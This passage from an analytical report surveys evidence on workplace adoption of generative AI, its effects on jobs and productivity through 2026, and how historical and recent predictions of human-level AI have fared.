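A firm counts as an AI user whether one employee tried a chatbot last week or the whole firm depends on it. Surveys of workers show how intensively people use AI. The main American one, by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, has run since August 2024, and Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* publishes its results. In August 2026, 40.5% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, almost exactly the same as in November 2025. They used it in 5.3% of all working hours and estimated that it saved 2.1% of all working hours. Averaged over all workers, including those who never use it, that is about two hours of use and 50 minutes saved in a 40-hour week.

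These figures are approximate. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives 4.1% of hours for the third quarter of 2024 and 6.3% for the second quarter of 2026, so the August figure was a drop. Each round has only about 4,500 respondents, who estimate their own hours, so part of both the rise and the drop could be noise. In November 2024, the same economists could only put the share between 1.3% and 5.4%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*.

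The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected generative AI to assist 10% of working hours in 2030, and their forecast is on track so far. If the trend since 2024 continued in a straight line, the share would reach about 8% by the end of 2030 starting from the August figure, and about 12% starting from the spring one.

Daily use is also uncommon. Gallup found that 52% of American workers used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, but only 15% used it every day (Semafor, *More US employees are using AI, poll finds*, 2026). The OECD surveyed nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries and found that fewer than 10% used generative AI for work daily (Nairametrics, *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge*, 2026). That survey included people without jobs, which lowers the figure.

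Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call this pattern "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of American occupations, at least a fifth of workers use generative AI. But among individual tasks, the researchers found fewer than 3% where most of the people doing the task used it, according to Exame's *IA já chegou a 80% das ocupações nos EUA* (2026). People who do much the same work in the same job often differ in whether they use AI at all. This suggests that a good deal of potential use isn't happening yet, even where nothing technical prevents it.

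Hours spent using AI will become a less reliable measure of its use as agents spread. An accountant who gives an agent two hours of work and then does something else may report five minutes of AI use. Agents are probably still too rare to distort the national figure much. Of the small business owners in Goldman Sachs' survey who used AI, 18% used agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026) reports a McKinsey survey in which about two in ten respondents said their organisations were expanding agents across the whole business. At companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share expanding their use of agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while at smaller ones it stayed at 22%.

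These are the closest available figures for decisions made without people, but they are a poor measure. They count an agent that drafts a refund for a manager to approve the same as one that pays it. Long before ChatGPT, banks and advertising platforms were also making millions of automatic decisions a day about card payments and which advertisement to show. A count of automatic decisions would therefore have been high in 2020, but it would not have been evidence of AGI.

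### Jobs

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), one of the most careful early studies, found that chatbots had no measurable effect on workers' earnings or hours. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers. They matched the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared chatbot users with non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared. The result held in every occupation, and the data ruled out an average effect larger than 1%. Users said they saved about 3% of their time, far less than participants saved in most trials.

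The Danish data end in 2024, when firms had few useful agents, and comparing people who already have jobs can't show whether firms hired fewer beginners. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied records from ADP, a large American payroll company, covering millions of workers through June 2026. They found no widespread job losses across the economy, and experienced workers in exposed occupations had not fallen behind. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in those occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed ones. The gap was 13% a year earlier.

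Young people's employment fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 10% in the rest, according to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* (2026). If both groups started at 100, they are now at 89 and 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. This gap is often wrongly reported as a 19% fall, but almost half of it comes from growth in the other occupations. Firms mostly hired fewer young people and did not cut their pay.

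Whether AI caused this is still disputed. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, which slowed hiring in some of the same industries. The August version of the study partly answers this objection by showing that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and that it remains when technology companies and computing jobs are excluded. But the study's economists describe their results as patterns, not estimates of what AI caused. InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026) lists several of their reservations: the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI spread, and national surveys show smaller gaps than the ADP data.

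Fairlie and Wu (2026), however, found in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* that unemployment among new graduates had not risen significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. They used the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026, when most graduates are looking for their first job. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking as unemployed did not change the result.

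Both studies can be right, because they measure different things. If a graduate who would once have become a junior programmer works in a hospital office instead, employment in an exposed occupation is lower but unemployment is no higher. She may earn less, but neither study would record that. The government survey also includes far fewer young graduates than the ADP data includes young workers, so it is less likely to detect a small change.

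Evidence from other countries is inconclusive. Banque de France, in *Generative AI* (2026), reports that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, with no visible fall in total employment. This is close to the American pattern. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so a generally weak market for beginners could explain much of the decline in Canada. In the United States, young people's employment in less exposed jobs grew, which supports AI as an explanation for the decline in exposed ones.

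The Yale Budget Lab measured how quickly the mix of American occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release and compared this with the years after computers and the internet arrived. In October 2025 it found that the mix was changing only slightly faster than in those periods, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* reported in July 2026 that the lab had still found no changes due to AI. This is weaker evidence against the Stanford result than it seems, because a measure of the whole economy could easily miss a fall confined to young workers in highly exposed jobs. If people aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of all jobs and two in five of those jobs are highly exposed, an 11% fall in the exposed jobs removes only about 0.35% of the country's jobs.

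Companies' own explanations for layoffs are less useful. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 American layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI, or about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so AI was the stated reason for about 0.3% of them. The count leaves out jobs that firms never advertised, but it includes cuts that managers would rather blame on technology than on weak sales. Another count, by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, fell from 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 to 1,265 in October, then rose to 20,992 in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). Changes in AI's usefulness cannot explain swings that large over six months.

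In an OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries, 11% of firms that used AI had reduced their staff over the past year, compared with 12% of those that did not use it, according to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026). Only 9% of the AI users that had cut staff said AI played an important part, which is about 1% of all AI-using firms. Successful, growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI, which could hide some of AI's effect on jobs.

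Effects are larger in a few occupations. Infobae reports that employment in American call centres is 39% below its earlier trend. With the same number of calls, the 14% gain in Brynjolfsson's trial would have reduced the staff needed by only about 12%. So either firms now use much better systems, or something else, such as moving the work abroad, explains much of the shortfall.

### Productivity and revenue

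AI could increase output without reducing employment, which would raise labour productivity. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson estimated that American labour productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average of 1.4% over the previous decade, and argued that the benefits of AI were starting to appear. But productivity had also grown by more than 2% in 2024, when workers thought AI was saving only 1.6% of their time.

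The survey of workers gives a rough idea of how much of this AI could explain. The share of time saved rose by about half a percentage point in two years. If workers had turned all the time saved into extra output, AI would have added about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, less than a quarter of the acceleration that Brynjolfsson describes. Nairametrics reports a slightly higher estimate from the OECD, which puts the potential gains from existing adoption at 0.2 to 0.6 points a year but says they have yet to appear fully in economic statistics.

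Managers haven't noticed much of a gain either. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, about nine in ten executives said it had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firm over the past three years. Over the next three, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% in total and reduce employment by 0.7%. Executives can misjudge AI's effects, as programmers did in METR's trial. But those programmers thought AI had helped them when it hadn't, and executives who make the same mistake would be unlikely to miss a large gain.

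Productivity figures for 2026 will be hard to interpret. American payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, and if output keeps growing while employment stays flat, output per worker will rise whether or not AI is the cause. Spending on AI also raises output before anyone uses the equipment, and so far building AI has had a larger measurable effect on the economy than using it. Lichtenberg reports that American investment in AI hardware was $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of GDP, though part of that money goes to chips made abroad, which do not count towards American output. Goldman Sachs estimated that data centres had added 319,000 construction jobs above the normal trend.

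AI companies' revenue is much smaller than investment in AI. Companies around the world are spending more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2026. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was about $3.7 billion, roughly 0.01% of American GDP. In late 2025, Mint put the whole industry's AI revenue at about $50 billion a year, which is 0.16% of American GDP and includes sales to many customers abroad. Revenue has grown since, but even six times that figure would be less than 1% of GDP. Mint also reported an estimate that AI companies would need revenue of $650 billion a year, about 2% of today's American GDP, to justify their planned spending.

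AI can be useful without bringing in much revenue. Among the small business owners in Goldman Sachs' survey who used AI, 73% used free tools or paid less than $100 a month. If AI saves an owner five hours a month, it is worth more to her than it costs, and AI companies' revenue doesn't include the difference. Revenue is still a fairly good measure of dominance, because a company that supplied a large share of the economy's labour would earn a lot from it, unless competition had pushed the price almost to zero.

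### Software

Software development offers the strongest evidence for the claim that AI already dominates some kind of work. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. In the American survey of workers, 87% of computer scientists used generative AI, compared with 10% of practical nurses. Programmers can test the results within minutes, and their work is already text on a computer.

Writing code is only part of the job, however. Google DeepMind reports that a person had to guide or contribute to 88% of changes, so AI handled about one in eight alone. People's share of the effort may be far smaller than 88%, because a change counts as guided whether an engineer typed one sentence or rewrote half of it. But people are still involved in most changes, even at a company that builds some of the best models in the world and has every reason to use them.

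Checking takes up part of the time AI saves. In a survey by Fullstory, a software company, 80% of people who work on websites and apps said AI had increased the time they spent reviewing. At small businesses, 41% of respondents reported a significant increase, compared with 46% at large companies.

There are probably fewer programming jobs than there would have been without AI, but how many fewer is uncertain. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Board found that programming employment growth had nearly halved since ChatGPT's release, leaving about 500,000 fewer jobs after three years than they would have expected, according to The Decoder. They warned against reading this as a count of lost jobs. Employment was still growing, and the estimate depends on how long the earlier hiring boom would have lasted without AI. An earlier study by several American universities found that programmers' difficulties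 began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it.

The market for software is also changing in a way that employment figures don't measure. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. This is direct evidence of transformation and should worry investors in software companies, but it covers only individual purchases, and firms that build their own tools also have to maintain them.

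### Is slow adoption unavoidable?

Most of these results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will spread slowly, which they also make in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Their best-known example of this is electricity. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power used to drive machinery in American factories around 1900 and about 78% in 1929, according to Warren Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983).

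The delay came mainly from the layout of factories, not the quality of the motors. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long overhead shafts connected to every machine by belts. Many owners first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in cheaper and brighter single-storey buildings. But this required new factories, and few owners wanted to abandon old ones before they wore out.

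The OECD describes a similar pattern today, with many firms using standard AI tools for isolated tasks and only a few adapting AI to their own operations. If the comparison holds, current productivity figures are little guide to AI's eventual effect and give no reason to expect that effect soon.

People who expect faster change reply that AI is already spreading faster than earlier technologies. According to the GenAI Adoption Tracker, generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took. But a computer cost thousands of dollars in the 1980s, and an employer had to buy one for each desk, whereas a chatbot runs on computers that employers already have. The comparison shows that access no longer holds adoption back, but not that firms reorganise any faster, and the small share of working hours spent using AI suggests that most firms have not yet reorganised.

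The growth at large firms is better evidence for the reply. Their rate of use rose by about 11 percentage points in eight months, and they employ most American workers. Under the slow-diffusion argument, we would expect the most resistance at these firms because they have the most complicated procedures, but they can afford the specialists who connect AI to old systems. In the OECD's figures, the gap in adoption between firms with at least 250 employees and those with fewer than 50 grew from 23 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2025.

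Improvements in AI have so far had surprisingly little effect on how much people use it at work. The best models' time horizon in METR's tests rose about sixtyfold between December 2024 and September 2026. But the share of working hours in which Americans used generative AI rose by at most about half between the summers of 2024 and 2026. This is strong evidence against the idea that deployment automatically follows capability.

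This evidence is weaker against Aschenbrenner, who expected the jump to come only with drop-in remote workers. The latest survey of workers took place before GPT-6 Astra came out, and nobody yet has national data on what firms do with agents of that quality. Firms are not planning for a jump. In the latest Census figures, 25.0% of firms use AI now and 28.2% expect to within six months.

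## How earlier predictions of human-level AI turned out, 1950 to 2022

Researchers have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s, and most of their deadlines have passed without it. Sceptics often cite this record against the forecasts of 2023 and 2024. But writers often misquote the best-known examples, and in the past decade forecasters have also expected AI to pass particular tests much later than it did.

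| Speaker | Said in | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | A computer passes for a person with 30% of questioners | About 2000 | Clearly met in 2025 |
| Simon | 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Missed |
| Good | 1962 | Machines smarter than people cause an explosion in science | 1978 | Missed |
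| Minsky | 1967 | The problem of AI is largely solved | "Within a generation" | Missed |
| Japan's government | 1981 | Intelligent computers | About 1991 | Missed |
| Vinge | 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Missed |
| Hinton | 2016 | AI does better than radiologists | 2021, perhaps 2026 | Met for some scans, not for the job |
| Musk | 2019 | A million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Missed |

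### Turing, Simon and Minsky

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether a computer could pass for a person in a typed conversation. He expected that in about fifty years a computer with a billion bits of memory would do this well enough that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. Computers had that much memory well before 2000, but the software took much longer. In 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled 10 of 30 judges, probably because they excused its mistakes. The first convincing pass came in 2025, when people in a study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen talked to GPT-4.5 and a real person for five minutes and took the model for the human 73% of the time.

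Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, made four predictions at a banquet in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He had written the speech with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) points out that a computer did not beat the world champion until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open question in algebra, in 1996. The other two predictions are too vague to judge. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four "a highly successful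 exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. He was right that computers could do such things, but the chess and theorem predictions took about forty years to come true, so his ten-year forecast would have been useless for planning.

The chess prediction seemed to matter because many early researchers thought a machine that played great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, suggests that this belief was one source of their optimism. Deep Blue won at chess but could do nothing else, which disproved the idea.

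Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". A more famous quotation attributed to him is probably not genuine. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in *Life* magazine, quotes him as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", and that it would reach genius level a few months later.

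Minsky denied having said what Darrach quoted and, according to Pamela McCorduck's history of the field, wrote a long rebuttal at the time. Other evidence supports him. Darrach describes watching the robot Shakey roll down a corridor, look into rooms and push a block off a platform, but Bert Raphael, who helped to run the project, said his team never demonstrated anything for Darrach because they were changing computers throughout his visit. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Muehlhauser could not find a copy of the rebuttal, so some doubt remains about whether Minsky was misquoted, but the quotation is too unreliable to count as his forecast.

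### Simon on machines and management

Simon's most quoted forecast, that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", comes from his 1960 essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" Many writers date it to 1965, when he reprinted the essay in a book, and so put the deadline at 1985 instead of 1980. They also tend to omit the passage that follows, in which Simon lists the work he expected people to keep.

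Simon treated what machines could do and who would have a job as separate questions. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes his forecast that in "much less than twenty-five years" machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation. He also thought it would be surprising if computers took more than a decade to match the brain at solving problems. But he added that being able to build such machines "says nothing of how we shall use them".

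Simon predicted how firms would use computers by applying comparative advantage, the principle that people and machines should each do the work at which they are relatively best. Suppose a computer is a thousand times faster than a bookkeeper at keeping the books and a hundred times faster than a stenographer at taking dictation. An hour of computer time can then save 1,000 hours of bookkeeping or 100 hours of dictation. If the firm doesn't have enough computer time for both, it should use the computer for the books and employ people to take dictation, even though the computer is faster at both. For the same reason, Simon thought that computers might make investment decisions while executives dealt with employees' grievances.

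He expected people to keep work that required moving about and handling things in untidy places, such as operating earth-moving machines. They would also still solve some unusual problems and provide some services that depend on meeting face to face. Fewer people would do an organisation's daily work, and more would maintain the system that did it. RAND's *What have computers to do with management?* (1959) similarly argued that as programming problems were solved, the choice between a person and a computer would depend less on feasibility and more on economics.

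Langlois thinks Simon's predictions about work have held up remarkably well. People still hold most of the kinds of jobs on Simon's list. But this doesn't confirm Simon's argument, because he predicted that people would keep these jobs even when machines could do them. Machines could not do them in 1980 or 1985, which is a simpler explanation for why people kept them.

Even if the argument is right that people will still have work, that work may also not pay a decent wage. If an hour of computer time costs $300 and the computer can do a hundred hours of dictation in that hour, no firm will pay a person more than $3 an hour for dictation. If the price of computer time falls to $3, the limit falls to three cents. Comparative advantage therefore protects people's incomes only while computer time is scarce. It was very scarce in 1960, when a computer filled a room, but companies can now run many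 copies of an AI model at once.

Firms can also stop needing a task. Simon's example was hypothetical, but relative speed was a poor guide to which of its two jobs would last. Stenographers have almost vanished, partly because managers began typing their own letters, while the United States still has more than a million bookkeeping clerks.

### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

The AI boom of the 1980s was mainly about expert systems, a narrower kind of program. An expert system applies hundreds or thousands of if-then rules, which programmers write after interviewing specialists. The first commercial success, R1, helped Digital Equipment Corporation configure customers' computer orders. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, roughly 0.5% of its revenue. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, and the AI industry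 grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The United States and Britain responded with their own research programmes. Japan spent about $400 million before the project ended in 1992. Its engineers built computers that could carry out many steps of logical reasoning at once, but they did not build the planned machines that would converse and translate easily. Cheaper ordinary computers soon caught up with the project's hardware. Expert systems also disappointed many buyers, because programmers had to keep rewriting their rules as products changed and the systems failed on cases that no rule covered.

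Hardly anyone had predicted AGI before this bust, although people often cite it as an earlier failure to build AGI. In a large collection, Muehlhauser found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and all three were based on trends in computing power, not on expert systems. Senior researchers were already worried about inflated expectations in 1984, when they introduced the term "AI winter" at a conference panel. The boom is better evidence about forecasts of business use than about forecasts of AGI. Some firms made real savings on well-defined tasks, and investors wrongly assumed the same method would work for a much wider range.

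### Vinge, Hinton and Musk

In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that within thirty years people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. That period ended in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, which was not superhuman in any general sense. Vinge also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence was created before 2005 or after 2030, and that range has not yet ended.

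Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in November 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. AI became very good at finding particular diseases in particular kinds of scan, but radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, carry out procedures and discuss results with other doctors. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

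Musk predicted in December 2015 that Tesla's cars would have complete autonomy in about two years. In April 2019 he told investors that he felt very confident of having robotaxis the following year, and that more than a million Teslas would be able to drive themselves. Tesla did not open a robotaxi service until June 2025, with a few cars in Austin, each with an employee on board to monitor it.

Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. So some cars could drive themselves by Musk's deadline, but only in an area that Waymo had mapped in detail. Simon observed in 1960 that engineers can either make a machine flexible enough for its surroundings or simplify the surroundings to suit the machine. Langlois gives the example of railways, which crossed rough country only after builders had laid track. Musk bet on making cars flexible,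 which took far longer than he expected. His record on cars is a good reason to discount his dates for AI, but not the dates of people who have forecast more accurately.

### Do forecasters always say twenty years?

Judging how a typical forecaster behaves requires a broader sample than a list of famous failures. *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

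About a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. This distance is convenient because it is near enough to make the research seem worthwhile but too far away for anyone to hold the forecaster to it. The 15 predictions that had already failed were clustered similarly. But Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death.

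Armstrong and Sotala's most striking conclusion, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was the result of a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) explains the mistake in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, on the website of AI Impacts, the research group that runs the surveys of AI researchers. The data had no column for whether a person was an expert. One column recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, and one of its eight possible entries was "expert authority", which seems to have meant relying on an expert's intuition without giving reasons. Armstrong and Sotala treated the 62 predictions with this entry as the experts' and the other 33 as the non-experts'.

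As a result, Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups. Ben Goertzel, who builds AI systems, counted as a non-expert, while Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake. By then, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh had repeated the claim in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), and some writers still cite it.

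Armstrong then compared the predictions by the forecaster's actual field:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups do seem to differ. People who had chosen to work on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. This fits the earlier suggestion by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Armstrong's co-author, that optimists are more likely to join companies pursuing AGI. But the correction doesn't show that experts are more accurate, because most of the predicted dates were still in the future.

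A 1972 survey is evidence against the idea that researchers have always said human-level AI is twenty years away. Muehlhauser reports that of the 67 British and American computer scientists surveyed, 27% expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years, which meant after 2022. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* concludes that researchers may have been extremely optimistic at first but soon adopted views much like those of recent decades.

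In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) judged by eye that the median forecast had been moving back by about a year every year. One possible explanation is that people with no real idea when human-level AI will arrive might, in any decade, choose a date 10 to 50 years away, because an earlier one seems reckless and a later one overconfident. This explanation works poorly for the company leaders of 2023 and 2024, almost all of whom named dates less than ten years away. They may have had other bad reasons for their dates, but the dates were close enough to check.

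### When AI arrived sooner than expected

Forecasters have often underestimated how soon AI would succeed at a particular test. After Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that it would take ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, less than two years later, in March 2016.

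The surveys of AI researchers allow a broader check because they covered 32 specific milestones. Alexander graded the forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly* in mid-2023, and the 2016 survey did well. By his count, AI had reached six milestones earlier than the median forecast and six later, and respondents had correctly predicted that it would write a good high-school history essay in 2023.

Predictions in the next survey, in summer 2022, were much less accurate. AI reached nine milestones before the median predicted date and none after it. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Some of these had already happened when respondents answered. For example, an AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but respondents expected this in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more milestones about three months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected these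 to take four to ten years.

Alexander thinks respondents gave answers that sounded reasonable: a few years for a task that seems easy, five to ten for a medium one and about fifty for a hard one. In 2016 the medium tasks happened to be about five to ten years away, but by 2022 they no longer were. This would explain why the median forecast for a milestone moved back three years between the surveys, despite six years of rapid progress. It would also mean that the 2016 survey was accurate partly by luck. Alexander graded the survey too early to see its largest error. Respondents in 2016 expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, but AI was doing so by 2026.

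People with measured forecasting skill did no better on AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, and in 2025 it checked the questions whose outcomes were known. Four were about AI: three on language model tests and one on when an AI would first earn a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

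| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters' median prediction had been 2035 and the experts' 2030. Both groups underestimated AI progress on all four questions, and the superforecasters did worse than the experts on each, although the two groups were about equally accurate across the whole tournament. They were not simply pessimistic about technology, since both were too optimistic about climate technologies such as cheap hydrogen. Four questions is a small sample, however, and progress on one language test tends to go with progress on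 the others.

The record of forecasts on Metaculus is less gloomy. Vasco Grilo, one of the site's forecasters, examined 1,373 settled yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. Alexander reports that the site's forecasts clearly beat a simple statistical rule on both sets, but the improvement was about 30% smaller on AI. The AI questions may simply have been harder. Most of them covered a few months or years, so they can't show whether the site's AGI forecasts are any good.

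### Does past failure predict present failure?

The failure of past forecasts doesn't by itself show whether a current forecast is also too early. If AGI arrives in some year, every forecast of an earlier year must fail, so people in 2026 would see an unbroken run of missed deadlines whether AGI was one year away or a hundred. The missed deadlines do show that early forecasters were overconfident.

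It might still be informative in the way that a long wait for a bus is. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After n failed attempts, the chance of at least one success in the next k is

k / (n + k + 1)

The field of AI took its name from a summer meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each of the 70 years since then counts as one failed attempt, the chance of success in the next four years is 4/75, or about 5%. But a year of research in 1960 involved only a few dozen people and very slow computers. Suppose we count research effort instead of years, and the cumulative total doubles every two years. The next four years would then contain three times as much effort as the previous 70. If the past still counts as 70 attempts, the next four years count as 210, and the same formula gives 210/281, or about 75%. Neither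 figure is a serious forecast, but the difference shows that we can conclude little from the record of failure, because the result depends almost entirely on how much the early years should count.

The failure of the early predictions should probably count for little, because researchers then did not have nearly enough computing power. The IBM 704, a leading scientific computer of the late 1950s, performed about 12,000 calculations a second. It would have needed more than two trillion years to perform 10^24 operations, the lowest estimate in Cotra's biological anchors of the computation required. If she was even roughly right, no program could have met Simon's or Minsky's deadline. Companies have since used more than 10^25 operations to train a single model. Funding also changed, and around 2015 Muehlhauser quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that industry had probably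 invested more in AI in five years than governments had since the field began. Methods changed too, from handwritten rules to networks that learn from data.

Every boom has had new methods and more money, so change alone isn't evidence of success. The optimists of the 1960s could also point to recent breakthroughs. Armstrong and Sotala argue that people can estimate fairly well how long steady work will take, but not when a new insight will come. In 2012 they wrote that nobody could predict, for example, when the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, would be solved. AI helped to prove it in November 2026. If AGI still needs such an insight, more computing power does not guarantee AGI by any particular year, though AI may now help to find the insight.

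The usual list of failures is also a biased sample. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, notes that insiders and developers wrote most of the histories of AI. About 70% of the individual forecasts that Muehlhauser examined came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists in the 1990s, and the people one writer interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Most early papers on AI did not predict a date for human-level AI. People who expect it soon have more reason to announce their predictions. In a quick comparison of similar groups, *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* found that the dates predicted in surveys were up to 23 years later than those in public statements.

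Some well-informed people were sceptical even during the first boom. In 1963 Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in a 1965 report that the methods of the time would not lead to general intelligence, and Muehlhauser found his reasons largely correct. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that, by any reasonable standard available then, the experts at Dartmouth should have been more reliable than Dreyfus, an outsider, yet Dreyfus was right. Someone choosing whom to believe in 1965 would have had to examine the arguments rather than rely on credentials.

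Earlier predictions often failed because people inferred too much from success at a narrow task. Early researchers saw a program play chess or prove simple theorems and inferred that general intelligence was close. Hinton saw a network read scans and inferred that it would soon replace radiologists, and Musk saw cars steer themselves on a motorway and inferred that they would soon drive themselves everywhere. Aschenbrenner's argument has the same weakness, because he infers from exam results that AI will be able to do a remote worker's whole job, although he starts from a system with far broader abilities. Huang's prediction that AI would do well on every human test doesn't depend on such an inference, and recent errors in forecasts of test results have mostly underestimated progress.

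## How the predictions of 2023 and 2024 have turned out so far

The table scores each prediction by the speaker's own definition and deadline, as of 5 December 2026. Capability, deployment and transformation have separate columns, and a dash means the speaker made no such claim. "Pending" means the deadline has not passed, and "too vague" means no observation could settle the claim. The table includes some predictions from 2025 because people often cite them with the earlier ones.

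| Prediction | Deadline | Capability | Deployment | Transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapiro: AGI | September 2024 | Missed | – | – |
| Little: massive disruption for nearly everyone | End of 2024 | – | – | Missed |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | – | Missed, except at Anthropic and some customers | – |
| Musk: AI smarter than any one person | End of 2025 | Missed | – | – |
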